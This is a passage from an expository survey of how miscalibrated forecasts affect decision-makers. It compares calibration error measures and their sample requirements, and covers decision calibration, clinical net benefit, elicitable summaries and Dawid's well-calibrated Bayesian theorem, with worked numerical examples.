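For the upper bound, suppose the forecast is v and the true frequency is q. Utilities are between 0 and 1, so replacing v with q changes the expected utility of any action by at most |q − v|. The action that looked best at v may be worth up to |q − v| less than it seemed, and the action that is best at q may be worth up to |q − v| more. The user therefore loses at most 2|q − v| at this forecast, and at most twice the ECE on average. The loss from the reversed umbrella forecasts is close to this limit. Hartline and colleagues state the bound without the factor of 2,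 but their own example contradicts that smaller bound.

The lower bound comes from the task with utility 1 − (a − y)², where trusting the forecasts lowers expected utility by the average squared gap. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so this loss is at least ECE².

Predictors with the same ECE can be near opposite ends of this range. If an event always happens and the forecast is always 0.99, the ECE is 0.01 and the CDL is between 0.01 and 0.02. A user with a threshold just above 0.99 makes the wrong choice every time. A second predictor uses the values 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1 equally often, and each is 0.01 too high. Its ECE is also 0.01, but its CDL is between 0.0001 and 0.0002. A user with a threshold of 0.495 makes the wrong choice only when the forecast is 0.50, which is one case in a hundred.

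The second predictor's smooth calibration error is also 0.01, because a gambler can profit by selling one ticket in every case. The smooth calibration error can therefore be much larger than the CDL, as here, or much smaller, as for the reversed umbrella forecasts.

### Why a sample cannot show that best response is safe

The CDL would be an ideal measure if we could estimate it from past forecasts and outcomes. This is possible for a predictor that uses only a few values, but not in general.

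Bairaktari and colleagues illustrate the problem using a perfectly calibrated predictor whose forecasts are spread evenly from 1/3 to 2/3. In a finite sample, no two cases have the same forecast, so every level set contains a single case and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. In the task with utility 1 − (a − y)², replacing each forecast v with the outcome y that followed would have raised utility by (v − y)². This gain is at least 1/9, because every forecast is at least 1/3 from both 0 and 1, and it averages about 0.24 regardless of sample size.

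It follows that no measure of calibration error can have both of these properties:

- For every collection of forecasts and outcomes, the measure is at least as large as the swap regret of anyone who best responds to the forecasts.
- For a calibrated predictor, the measure's value on a sample approaches 0 as the sample grows.

A sample is itself a collection of forecasts and outcomes, so a measure with the first property is at least 1/9 on every sample in the example and therefore cannot have the second property.

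More sophisticated statistics would not help. Another predictor could have the same spread of forecasts but always have the same outcome at each exact forecast value, with outcomes varying between values as irregularly as coin tosses. Users who knew the pattern could gain 0.24 in this task. But no forecast value comes up twice in a sample, so the sample looks just like one from the calibrated predictor. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the corresponding result for the average squared gap. If a predictor's forecasts can take any value near c, then for every method of estimating this gap there is a case where the estimate is off by at least c(1 − c)/2 on average, or 0.125 for c = 0.5, however large the sample.

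Most analysts avoid this problem by sorting the forecasts into bins and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the average outcome. Chatterjee and Barber note that the measured error depends heavily on the number of bins and can be zero for a miscalibrated predictor. For example, a bin from 45% to 55% contains all of the reversed umbrella forecasts. Their average is 50% and it rains on 50% of the days, so the measured error is zero.

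Chatterjee and Barber propose sorting the cases by forecast and multiplying each case's forecast error by the next case's. If two cases have the same forecast v and independent outcomes, this product is (q(v) − v)² on average. Neighbours in a long list have almost the same forecast, so the average product, which they call rankECE, is usually close to the average squared gap. It falls short only if the gap varies wildly between similar forecasts, as it does for the irregular predictor above. The expected value of rankECE is never larger than the true average squared gap, which is never larger than the CDL. A value clearly above zero is therefore evidence that some users are losing by trusting the forecasts, but a low value does not show that all users are safe. About 93,000 cases are needed to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.01 of its expected value.

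### Allowing only some reinterpretations

One way around the impossibility result is to compare users with a smaller set of alternatives. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Calibration Metric Be Both Testable and Actionable?*, consider only monotone reinterpretations, in which a higher forecast never gets a lower reading. Reading 0.4 as 0.2 and 0.6 as 0.8 is monotone, but exchanging 49.99% and 50.01% is not. Their cutoff calibration error is the largest value of

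|E[(Y − f(X)) · 1(a ≤ f(X) ≤ b)]|

over all intervals from a to b, where the second factor is 1 for forecasts inside the interval and 0 otherwise. No monotone reinterpretation can gain more than about twice this amount.

The cutoff calibration error also limits ordinary swap regret when a user has few actions. With a yes-or-no outcome, the forecasts that lead to a given action form an interval. If the forecasts were right on average over that interval, Foster and Vohra's argument would apply and no swap could help. If they are wrong by at most ε in total, swapping the action for another gains at most 2ε. The total swap regret is therefore at most 2ε times the number of actions, a bound of the kind Roth and Shi proved.

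The bound is weak when the user has many actions. Suppose a predictor uses 100 values between 0.3 and 0.7 equally often, and the event's frequency is alternately 0.2 above and 0.2 below the forecast from one value to the next. The errors of neighbouring values cancel, so the total error over any interval is at most the error from a single value, 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. A user with two actions has a swap regret of at most 0.008. But in the task with utility 1 − (a − y)², where every forecast has its own action, the swap regret is 0.04, or 20 times the cutoff calibration error.

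Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, work out which sets of reinterpretations we can test with a limited sample. Each reinterpretation defines a set of forecasts, those it moves to one half or above. The sample size needed depends on the VC dimension of these sets, which is the largest number of forecasts they can separate in every possible way. For monotone reinterpretations, each set contains all forecasts above some cutoff. Such sets can't include a lower forecast and leave out a higher one, so the VC dimension is only 1 and a modest sample is enough.

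Surprisingly, smooth reinterpretations are impossible to test with any finite sample. A function that changes no faster than the forecast can still cross one half as often as we like, by small amounts, so it can place any number of different forecasts above or below one half in any pattern. Smoothness made the smooth calibration error easy to estimate because a small change in the number of tickets changes the gambler's profit only slightly, but for a user with a threshold, a small change across the threshold reverses the decision.

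The same theory supports isotonic regression, a common method of correcting forecasts. It starts with the observed frequency at each forecast and merges neighbouring forecasts whose frequencies are in the wrong order, until the frequencies rise with the forecasts. The method minimises squared error, but Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, its result is almost as good for every bounded decision task as the best monotone reinterpretation of the forecasts. Users with different thresholds can therefore share one corrected forecast.

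Bairaktari and colleagues object that any limit on reinterpretations is somewhat arbitrary. Users care about what they could have gained, and they cannot easily check that the forecasts contain only errors of the permitted kind.

### Rounding forecasts before acting

In May 2026, Bairaktari and colleagues introduced a scheme that leaves the alternatives unrestricted but has users round the forecast and then best respond to the rounded number. Someone who rounds both 49.99% and 50.01% to 50% takes the same action every day, so they can't end up with the wrong action every day.

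They call their measure the soft-binned CDL. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number m and round each forecast at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, so that the average stays the same. With m = 4, a forecast of 0.3 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2.
2. Apply the formula for M to the rounded forecasts, but ignore errors that the rounding alone could have caused. This gives an error for that m.
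3. Do this for m = 2, 4, 8 and so on. For each m, take the larger of the error and 1/m. The smallest of these numbers is the soft-binned CDL.

The last step balances coarse rounding, which loses detail, against fine rounding, which leaves too few cases at each value to estimate the frequencies.

A user who knows that the soft-binned CDL is 0.01 should round predictions to multiples of 1/128. Their swap regret is then at most 2 × 0.01 + 2/128, or about 0.036, in any task with utilities between 0 and 1. In general, the bound can be up to four times the soft-binned CDL, so it is reassuring only when the soft-binned CDL is very small.

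Rounding also makes the ordinary ECE usable, since a user who responds to the rounded forecasts has a swap regret of at most twice the ECE of those forecasts. With m bins and T cases, the sampling errors in the bins add up to about √(m/T) and rounding adds an error of about 1/m, so the total error is smallest with about T^(1/3) bins, when it is about 1/T^(1/3). The soft-binned CDL can be estimated more precisely because only the bins near a user's threshold contribute much for that user, so a sampling error in a bin near 0.1 hardly matters to a user with a threshold of 0.5.

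The table compares the measures, ignoring constant factors. The last column shows how much larger a sample must be to make the estimation error ten times smaller.

| Measure | Limit on users' swap regret | Estimation error with T cases | Increase in sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | Full, for exact best response | Need not shrink | No sample is enough |
| Smooth calibration error | None | 1/√T | 100 times |
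| Its square root | Full, if forecasts get noise first | 1/T^(1/4) | 10,000 times |
| Cutoff calibration error | Monotone reinterpretations only | 1/√T | 100 times |
| ECE of rounded forecasts | Full, if users round | 1/T^(1/3) | 1,000 times |
| Soft-binned CDL | Full, if users round | log T/√T for calibrated forecasts | Somewhat over 100 times |

No measure with a full guarantee can improve on 1/√T. Even if a forecaster correctly says 50% before every toss of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails will differ by about √T after T tosses, so someone who bet on the wrong side will have regret of about 1/√T per toss. Raising the cutoff calibration error to a power to get a full guarantee, as with the smooth calibration error, leaves an estimation error of at least about 1/T^(1/3). ChatGPT Pro discovered the proof of this limit, and Bairaktari and colleagues checked it.

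### Tests on simulated data

Bairaktari and colleagues compared four measures on simulated cases with one feature x between 0 and 1. The event's true probability was

α(1 − 2x)² + (1 − α)x.

The probability rises steadily with x when α is 0, and is high at both ends and zero in the middle when α is 1. A logistic regression, which can only produce forecasts that rise or fall steadily with x, was fitted to 500 cases, and its calibration error was estimated from another 1,000. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the estimates.

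| Measure | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | 0.021 ± 0.014 | 0.028 ± 0.013 | 0.027 ± 0.016 | 0.025 ± 0.016 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.030 ± 0.012 | 0.068 ± 0.016 | 0.110 ± 0.016 | 0.136 ± 0.015 |
| ECE with ten bins | 0.043 ± 0.011 | 0.117 ± 0.015 | 0.140 ± 0.054 | 0.064 ± 0.065 |
| Soft-binned CDL | 0.016 ± 0.003 | 0.036 ± 0.006 | 0.080 ± 0.014 | 0.076 ± 0.034 |

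The soft-binned CDL has the smallest standard deviation in the first three columns, which Bairaktari and colleagues take as a sign that it is more reliable. But its values are also lower than the cutoff calibration error's. As a fraction of the average estimate, its standard deviation is smaller than the cutoff calibration error's only when α is 0 or 0.5.

They also tested whether each measure tracked the regret of users with a threshold of 0.35, for 200 random values of α. For the fitted model, every measure except the smooth calibration error was highly correlated with regret. They then replaced each forecast f with 1 − f, so that the best reinterpretation was no longer monotone. After this change, the cutoff calibration error was no longer correlated with regret, the soft-binned CDL was moderately correlated, and the binned ECE was still highly correlated. The binned ECE predicted these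 users' regret better than the newer soft-binned CDL, despite having a weaker theoretical guarantee. The soft-binned CDL was at a disadvantage because the users didn't round their forecasts. The test covers one decision task and one family of simulated data, so it provides little evidence about other users.

### Moving the threshold

A user who knows roughly how miscalibrated a predictor is can also change their decision threshold. Rothblum and Yona (2023), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, propose the threshold that minimizes worst-case regret over all predictors with a given amount of miscalibration. They derive formulas for this threshold, which can differ from the best threshold for calibrated forecasts.

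Suppose each forecast is within α of the true frequency, protection costs c, and the loss without it is 1. At a forecast of v, a user's average loss could exceed the lowest possible by up to v + α − c if they go without protection, or by up to c − (v − α) if they protect. These bounds are equal when v = c, so the usual rule of protecting when v is above c still minimizes the largest possible excess loss.

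But a frequency can't be negative, so if v is below α, protecting wastes at most c, which happens if the event never occurs. The two risks are then equal when v = 2c − α, so a user whose c is below α should lower the threshold to that value. For example, if c is 0.05 and forecasts may be off by 0.08, the user should protect at any forecast above 0.02. If forecasts may be off by 0.1 or more, they should always protect. Many of the cost-loss ratios that Richardson collected are 0.05 or less, so the adjustment could matter in practice. The rule is cautious, though, and a user who knows whether the forecasts are too high or too low can do better by correcting them.

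### When miscalibrated clinical models do harm

Medical researchers often measure the value of a risk model by its net benefit. If doctors treat every patient whose forecast is above a threshold t, the net benefit is

(share of patients treated who have the disease) − t/(1 − t) · (share treated who do not),

where both shares are out of all patients. The weight t/(1 − t) makes treatment neither good nor bad on average for patients whose risk is exactly t. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, call a model harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. Doctors would then do better without the model.

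In simulations of models that were miscalibrated in different ways, miscalibration always lowered the net benefit but only sometimes made a model harmful. A model was harmful when it underestimated risks and the threshold was below the overall event rate, or when it overestimated risks and the threshold was above that rate. Models whose forecasts were too extreme could do harm in both ways, while those whose forecasts were too moderate never did harm.

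The thousand-day example shows the same pattern if we treat the days as patients and rain as the disease. The next table gives the net benefit per 1,000 patients for the original forecasts (0.2 and 0.6), forecasts that are too extreme (0.1 and 0.7), and forecasts that are too moderate (0.3 and 0.5). The second column gives the net benefit of treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is higher.

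| Threshold | No model | Calibrated | Too extreme | Too moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 294 | 294 | 265 | 294 |
| 0.25 | 200 | 233 | 233 | 200 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 | −71 | 0 |

The extreme forecasts come from the overconfident predictor. As before, they do harm when the threshold lies between a forecast and the true frequency, as it does here at thresholds of 0.15 and 0.65. The moderate forecasts only waste the model's information, at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.55.

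At a threshold of 0.40, which is the event rate, all three sets of forecasts are equally useful. Van Calster and Vickers likewise found that miscalibration mattered less when the threshold was close to the event rate. It also mattered less for models that better separated patients with the disease from those without it. When most forecasts are far from the threshold, a moderate error rarely moves a forecast across it.

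## Outcomes with more than two values

Suppose a town floods whenever the river rises above 15, and the forecast level for some days is 10. If the average level on those days is 10, then E[Y | f(X) = 10] = 10, and the forecast is calibrated in the sense used so far. The river could be at 10 on all of those days, in which case the town doesn't need a flood barrier. But it could also be at 0 on half of them and at 20 on the other half, in which case the town floods half the time. If a barrier costs 2 a day and a flood costs 10, going without the barrier would then cost 5 a day on average. The town can't tell from the forecast which case it is in.

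This problem can't arise with a yes-or-no outcome. An average of 0.3 can only come from an event that happens 30% of the time, so the average fixes the whole distribution. The expected utility of an action a is

U(a, 0) + E[Y] · (U(a, 1) − U(a, 0)),

which depends on the outcome only through its average.

The average river level is also enough information for some users of a forecast. Suppose a hydroelectric plant can either earn 3 per unit of river level or accept a fixed payment of 25. At a calibrated forecast of 10, it expects to earn 30 from the river, so it should turn down the fixed payment, however much the level varies. In general, if utility is linear in the outcome, meaning that U(a, y) = c(a) + s(a) · y for each action a, then each action's average utility equals its utility at the average outcome. The proof that best response is the best rule then works as before.

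Other users need a forecast of something else. The town needs the probability that the level will exceed 15, because its utility is linear in that probability. Someone whose damage grows with the square of the level needs a forecast of the average square. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, describe a common strategy of replacing the outcome y with a list of features of y, chosen so that users' losses are linear in the features. If the outcome has finitely many possible values, a list with one indicator for each value works for every user. The forecast then gives the probability p(y) of each value, and the expected utility of any action a is the sum of p(y) · U(a, y) over all values y, which is linear in these probabilities.

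### Calibration of whole distributions

A forecast for an outcome with several values can therefore be a list p of probabilities, one for each value. A predictor is distribution calibrated if, for every list p it gives and every outcome y,

P(Y = y | f(X) = p) = p(y).

Among the days with a forecast of 50% dry, 30% rain and 20% snow, half must be dry, 30% rainy and 20% snowy. With this definition, the optimality theorem holds for any number of outcomes.

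Distribution calibration is hard to check when there are many outcomes because the number of possible forecasts can be huge. Suppose there are 20 possible outcomes, and every forecast gives ten of them a probability of 4% and the other ten 6%. There are 184,756 such forecasts. With 40 outcomes, half at 2% and half at 3%, there are about 138 billion. Zhao and colleagues point out that the data needed to check distribution calibration grows in proportion to the number of forecasts a predictor can give, because each forecast has its own level set.

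Kiyani and colleagues credit *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) with showing that calibrating an existing predictor without making it less accurate requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

Calibration alone can require much less. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, study a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast. With d outcomes, methods that choose from a fixed grid of forecasts need about (1/ε)^d rounds to bring the average error down to ε, ignoring constants in the exponent. Their method needs about d^(1/ε), which is polynomial in d for a fixed ε. It improves on a 2025 result by Peng, in which the exponent grew roughly as 1/ε². This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound, because their forecaster averages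 past outcomes and doesn't try to preserve the information in an existing predictor. Even so, with 100 outcomes and an error of 0.1, the method would take 10²⁰ rounds if the constant in the exponent is 1.

In practice, most developers use weaker conditions. One is confidence calibration, which applies only to the most likely outcome. When its predicted probability is 80%, it must happen 80% of the time. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is exactly what a narrow set of users needs, namely those who either name an outcome and lose 1 if they are wrong, or say "I don't know" and take a fixed loss. Confidence calibration doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a day that isn't dry will bring rain or snow. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum propose a condition for users who ask whether the outcome belongs to some set, such as "rain or snow". A predictor can meet it with an amount of data polynomial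 in the number of outcomes.

### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues introduced decision calibration in 2021. Their idea is that differences between forecasts matter only if they could lead to different decisions. For a single user, we can group the cases by the action the user takes in response to the forecast. The predictor is decision calibrated for this user if, within each group, the average forecast equals the actual distribution of outcomes.

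Suppose someone organises an event every day. They can hold it outdoors, rent a tent that keeps out rain but collapses under snow, or hire a hall. The table shows their losses.

| Action | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tent | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Hall | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The predictor uses three forecasts, each on 100 days.

| Forecast (dry, rain, snow) | What happened | Best response | Expected loss per day | Actual loss per day |
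|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | Outdoors | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | Tent | 3.6 | 2 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | Tent | 4.4 | 6 |

The second and third forecasts are both wrong, so the predictor is not distribution calibrated. But the organiser rents a tent after either of them, and over those 200 days the average forecast and the actual distribution are both 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The predictor is therefore decision calibrated for the organiser, who expects to lose 900 over the 300 days and does lose 900. The organiser also has no swap regret. The 200 tent days cost 800, while the hall would have cost 1,000 on those days and staying outdoors 1,200.

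The same forecasts are not decision calibrated for a road crew that pays 1 to grit the roads and loses 4 if it snows on ungritted roads. The crew grits only when the forecast probability of snow is above 0.25, so it responds differently to the second and third forecasts. It expects to lose 180 over the 300 days but loses only 100.

A forecaster who doesn't know the users can aim for decision calibration for everyone with at most K actions. This is no easier than distribution calibration if errors must be exactly zero. Derr and colleagues prove that a predictor with finitely many forecasts is distribution calibrated if it is exactly right on average for every possible user with two actions. In the example, some of these users would act differently on the third forecast than on the other two, so that forecast would have to be right by itself. Allowing small errors makes the task easier, because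 a predictor with billions of different forecasts can be wrong at each of them, but the errors mostly cancel out for someone who sorts the forecasts into a few sets.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed to test or achieve approximate decision calibration grows at most polynomially with the number of actions, the number of outcomes and 1/ε. Expected losses are linear in the probabilities, so flat boundaries separate the forecasts that lead to different actions. Checking every user with K actions therefore means checking every way of dividing the space of forecasts with such boundaries, and a moderate sample is enough to estimate the errors for all these divisions at once.

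The method for correcting a predictor resembles the one for multicalibration. It finds the cut with the largest errors, shifts the forecasts in each part by the average error there, and repeats. The number of rounds is at most proportional to K/ε², and the squared error does not increase, apart from a small sampling error. Finding the worst cut exactly is hard, so the method replaces the sharp boundaries with gradual ones.

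Zhao and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers of the time. One estimated the probabilities of seven skin conditions from photographs of lesions, with an accuracy of about 90%. For a hospital deciding whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much greater than the loss expected from the forecasts. After correction, the two almost matched. They also generated 500 random decision tasks with three actions. Their method reduced both the average and the largest gap between expected and actual losses more than an older method called Dirichlet calibration did. The decisions got only slightly better, so the main benefit was that users could predict their losses.

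The experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, used 40,000 images for the correction and 10,000 for testing, and varied the number of categories from 10 to 1,000. The method still helped with 1,000 categories, but less, and it was more likely to fit noise in the data.

### A cautious rule for partly calibrated forecasts

In the tent example, the organiser could have saved 100 in total by hiring the hall after the third forecast, at a cost of 5 a day instead of 6. Decision calibration doesn't rule out such a missed saving, because it doesn't require the two forecasts that lead to renting a tent to be right separately. Kiyani and colleagues ask what someone should do if they know only the forecasts and the calibration guarantee.

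Full calibration means that E[h(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))] = 0 for every function h of the forecast. The guarantees that Kiyani and colleagues study require this only for a chosen set of functions, so many different true frequencies q(v) can be consistent with them. A cautious user picks the rule whose lowest average utility across these possibilities is highest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this user should still best respond, but to a worst-case distribution instead of the forecast, and they show how to compute that distribution from the forecast and the guarantee.

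If forecasts are only known to be right on average within certain ranges, a cautious user replaces each forecast with the average forecast in its range. Suppose the 0.2 and 0.6 forecasts in the thousand-day example came only with a guarantee that their overall average was right. A cautious user would ignore them and act on the base rate of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, they would never protect, at a cost of 800. Trusting the forecasts would have cost 700 in the example, but could cost as much as 1,300 under this guarantee.

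Once the guarantee includes decision calibration for this user, the worst-case distribution is the forecast itself, so the cautious user should trust the forecast. There is a short argument for this:

1. One possibility is that every forecast is true. No rule can do better than best response in that case, so no rule can guarantee more than the average utility that best response would bring if all the forecasts were true.
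2. Under decision calibration, best response always brings exactly that average utility, because the user can work it out correctly from the forecasts.

For the organiser, trusting the forecasts on the 200 tent days costs 800 under every possibility. Switching to the hall after the third forecast costs 700 given what actually happened, but 860 if the forecasts are true and 1,100 if all the snow falls after the second forecast. To know which of these costs to expect, the organiser would need a record of what followed each forecast. Adding further guarantees doesn't change the conclusion. One predictor can be decision calibrated for many users at once.

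This is weaker than the theorem for full calibration, under which best response beats every other rule based on the forecast in the world as it is. Under decision calibration, best response only has the best worst case. The result is most relevant for people who have no record to learn from, like the patient who decides on an operation once. These users are "cautious" in the sense that they worry about what the forecasts mean. They still care only about average utility, unlike the value-at-risk users discussed earlier, who want to avoid bad results in individual cases.

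Kiyani and colleagues tested the cautious rule on two datasets. They used a weaker guarantee than decision calibration, requiring only that forecast errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, in the sense that E[f(X) · (Y − f(X))] = 0. A neural network with a linear last layer has this property when training has minimised its squared error, so it needs no extra correction. In one task, the user chose staffing levels for a bicycle rental service based on forecasts of daily demand. In the other, the user chose how much to invest based on forecasts of California house prices. The table shows average utilities.

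| Test conditions | Trusting the forecast | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 |
| Bicycles, worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 |
| Bicycles, worst case for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Houses, ordinary data | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Houses, worst case for trusting | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Houses, worst case for the cautious rule | 0.160 | 0.164 |

On ordinary data, trusting the forecast was better both times, and caution lowered utility by 2% to 4%. In the worst cases for trusting the forecast, caution raised utility by 5% to 7%. Kiyani and colleagues constructed those cases from their own theory, so the test shows how much caution can help in such conditions, but not how often they occur.

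### Losses that are not linear

Decision calibration and the cautious rule both assume that utility is linear in whatever the forecaster predicts. This assumption often fails when the outcome is a list of quantities. Suppose a factory's output is the square root of the product of its steel and power supplies, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. If the factory gets 2 units of steel and no power on half of the days, and 2 units of power and no steel on the others, it gets an average of 1 unit of each. The formula gives an output of 1 for these averages, but the factory's actual output is 0 every day.

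Forecasting more features of the outcome can fix this. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) gives the first method that limits swap regret for all users with nonlinear losses over several quantities, as long as the losses don't change too steeply. In general, its bounds grow exponentially with the number of quantities, but they are better for some functions that economists often use, including Cobb-Douglas functions and Leontief functions, where output depends only on the scarcest input.

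Some simple kinds of loss need exponentially or even infinitely many features, so Tang and colleagues ask whether the required sample size has to depend on the number of features. They prove that it does for users who best respond exactly. Any test of approximate decision calibration with m features then needs a sample that grows at least as fast as √m. The proof constructs two situations that look almost identical in a small sample, although the predictor is decision calibrated in only one of them.

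If users respond gradually, the amount of data needed to correct a predictor depends on the number of actions and the permitted error, but not on the number of features. Tang and colleagues assume that a user picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β · expected loss), a formula economists also use to describe how people actually choose. With β = 10 and two actions with expected losses of 0.4 and 0.5, the user picks the better action about 73% of the time. As with the noisy forecasts in the previous section, the guarantee has a drawback. This user loses about 0.027 more on average than someone who always picks the better action.

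### Which summaries can be calibrated?

Forecasters often report a single summary of the distribution, such as the median or the variance, instead of all the probabilities. Forecasts of any summary are calibrated if, among the cases with forecast v, that summary of the actual outcomes equals v. For some summaries, even a perfect forecaster fails this test.

Suppose a dam keeps a river at 0 on every summer day and at 10 on every winter day, with equally many of each. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is 0 within each season. A forecaster who knows the season should forecast a variance of 0 every day. But that forecast puts all the days in one level set, where the mean is 5 and every outcome is 5 away from it, so the variance is 25.

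A forecaster who predicted a variance of 25 every day would be calibrated, but wrong about both seasons. If we also require calibration within each season, no forecast of the variance alone can succeed, because it would have to be 0 in each season and 25 for all the days together. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) shows this with an equivalent example.

Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, credit the first example of this kind to Jung and colleagues and identify which summaries have the problem. They call a summary elicitable if some loss function is smallest on average when the forecast equals the summary. The squared error (v − y)² elicits the mean, and the absolute error |v − y| elicits the median. A loss that penalizes low forecasts nine times as much per unit of error as high ones elicits the 90th percentile. They prove that,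 under mild conditions, the true values of a continuous summary always pass the calibration test if and only if the summary is elicitable. The same condition determines whether forecasters can multicalibrate it.

Pooling groups connects the two. If a loss function elicits a summary, and two groups have the same value v of that summary, then v minimizes the average loss in each group. The pooled group's average loss is a weighted average of the two, so v minimizes it too, and the pooled group also has the value v. A level set of true values pools groups that share a value, so the forecasts are calibrated. Conversely, if pooling can change a summary, two groups like the summer and winter days are enough to make the true values miscalibrated. To complete the proof, Noarov and Roth use an earlier theorem by Steinwart and colleagues that a suitable loss function exists for every continuous summary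 that pooling doesn't change, again under mild conditions.

The variance becomes usable if the forecaster reports the mean with it. The summer forecast has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0, and the winter forecast has a mean of 10 and a variance of 0, so the two no longer share a level set. More generally, among cases with the same mean m, the variance is the average of (y − m)², so pooling cases that also have the same variance leaves that variance unchanged.

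Noarov and Roth find the same pattern for expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk defined as the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst half. Suppose one investment always loses 10, and another loses 20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. For each, the average loss in the worst half of cases is 10. In an equal mix of the two, that average is 12.5. Expected shortfall therefore can't be calibrated alone, but it can if the forecaster also reports the cutoff at which the worst half begins. They also show that, in a large family of risk measures, only the mean, the quantiles and two technical variants of quantiles can be calibrated alone.

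*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) extends lower bounds on the data needed to multicalibrate means to cover other elicitable summaries, including quantiles if the distribution has a bounded density. Noarov and Roth also give a method for sequential forecasting, and *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) extends the definition of multicalibration in that setting beyond group membership.

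Summaries with only a few possible values, such as "low", "medium" and "high", are harder to treat approximately, because a tiny change in the probabilities can change the category. In *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*, Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026) have the forecaster predict a number that varies smoothly with the probabilities, then read the category off that number. This works if the categories have a natural order and only neighbouring ones share a boundary. A summary that reports the most likely of three outcomes doesn't meet this condition, because all three categories meet where the outcomes are equally likely.

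### Forecasts that come true and forecasts of losses

Derr and colleagues argue that people want calibration for two reasons. The first is that forecasts should come true, meaning that when the forecast is v, the average of the outcomes, or whatever other summary the forecaster uses, should be v. The second is that users should be able to estimate their losses correctly. For yes-or-no outcomes, calibration achieves both, giving every user what Gopalan and colleagues call "no regrets" and "no surprises". Derr and colleagues prove that the two aims coincide for such outcomes, given finitely many forecasts, if users with every threshold must be able to estimate their losses. Höltgen's argument about umbrella carriers leads to the same conclusion.

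A forecaster can estimate one loss correctly without being calibrated, even for a yes-or-no outcome. Someone who forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain every day can correctly predict a Brier penalty of exactly 0.25 each day, even if it never rains.

With more than two outcomes, forecasts can come true without letting users estimate their losses. The river forecast of 10 is a calibrated forecast of the average, but its squared error is 0 if the river is always at 10 and 100 if the level is 0 or 20. Loss estimates can also be right when the forecasts never come true. In a simplified version of an example from Derr and colleagues, one river is always at 10 and another is always at 20, but a forecaster swaps them, predicting 20 for the first and 10 for the second. The forecaster also predicts a squared error of 100 for each, which is exactly right because each level forecast is always off by 10.

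Distribution calibration achieves both aims but requires the amount of data described above. An option that needs less data is to forecast a summary together with the loss that remains when someone uses it. Derr and colleagues prove that if this pair of forecasts is calibrated, the loss estimate is right on average. The mean and the variance are such a pair, because the variance is the average squared error of using the mean as the forecast. Noarov and Roth show that such pairs can in general be calibrated together, even though the loss often can't be calibrated alone.

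Derr and colleagues illustrate the choice with a system that estimated each pupil's probability of graduating on time from Wisconsin's public schools. The authorities used these probabilities to sort pupils into low, medium and high risk of dropping out. The probabilities were not calibrated, even on average within each category, but pupils in the high-risk category graduated less often than the others, so the categories were correct in that sense. Whether the authorities could also have estimated the harm from putting pupils in the wrong category depends on how they valued each kind of mistake. Derr and colleagues consider anything beyond a correct ranking unnecessary here, because the policy used only the ranking. That seems right for deciding which pupils to help first, but an authority that had to budget for the number of likely dropouts would also need the probabilities to be right.

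## Calibration when outcomes are chosen by an opponent

A forecaster who learns from past records usually assumes that new cases will resemble old ones. This assumption can fail if the climate changes or a rival in a game switches tactics. To avoid it entirely, theorists imagine an opponent who picks each outcome to make the forecasts look bad. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain, the opponent chooses the weather, and then each sees what the other did. The forecaster can learn from earlier days but cannot assume that the next day will resemble them.

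### Dawid's theorem

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) asked what forecasters should believe about their own calibration. He considered a coherent forecaster, whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory. This forecaster starts with a probability for every possible sequence of weather, then each day forecasts the probability of rain tomorrow given everything that has happened so far.

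To test the forecaster, we choose a rule that picks out some of the days. The rule can use anything known the day before, including the forecast, but not the day's own weather. It might pick the days with forecasts close to 0.3, or the days that follow a wet day. The forecaster passes if the gap between the average forecast and the share of wet days on those days shrinks to zero. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability 1 to passing each such test that picks infinitely many days.

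The proof looks at the forecast errors on the chosen days. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, each error is zero on average, whatever happened before. Dawid divides the error on the nth chosen day by n and adds up the results. An error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum is at most

(1/4) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24,

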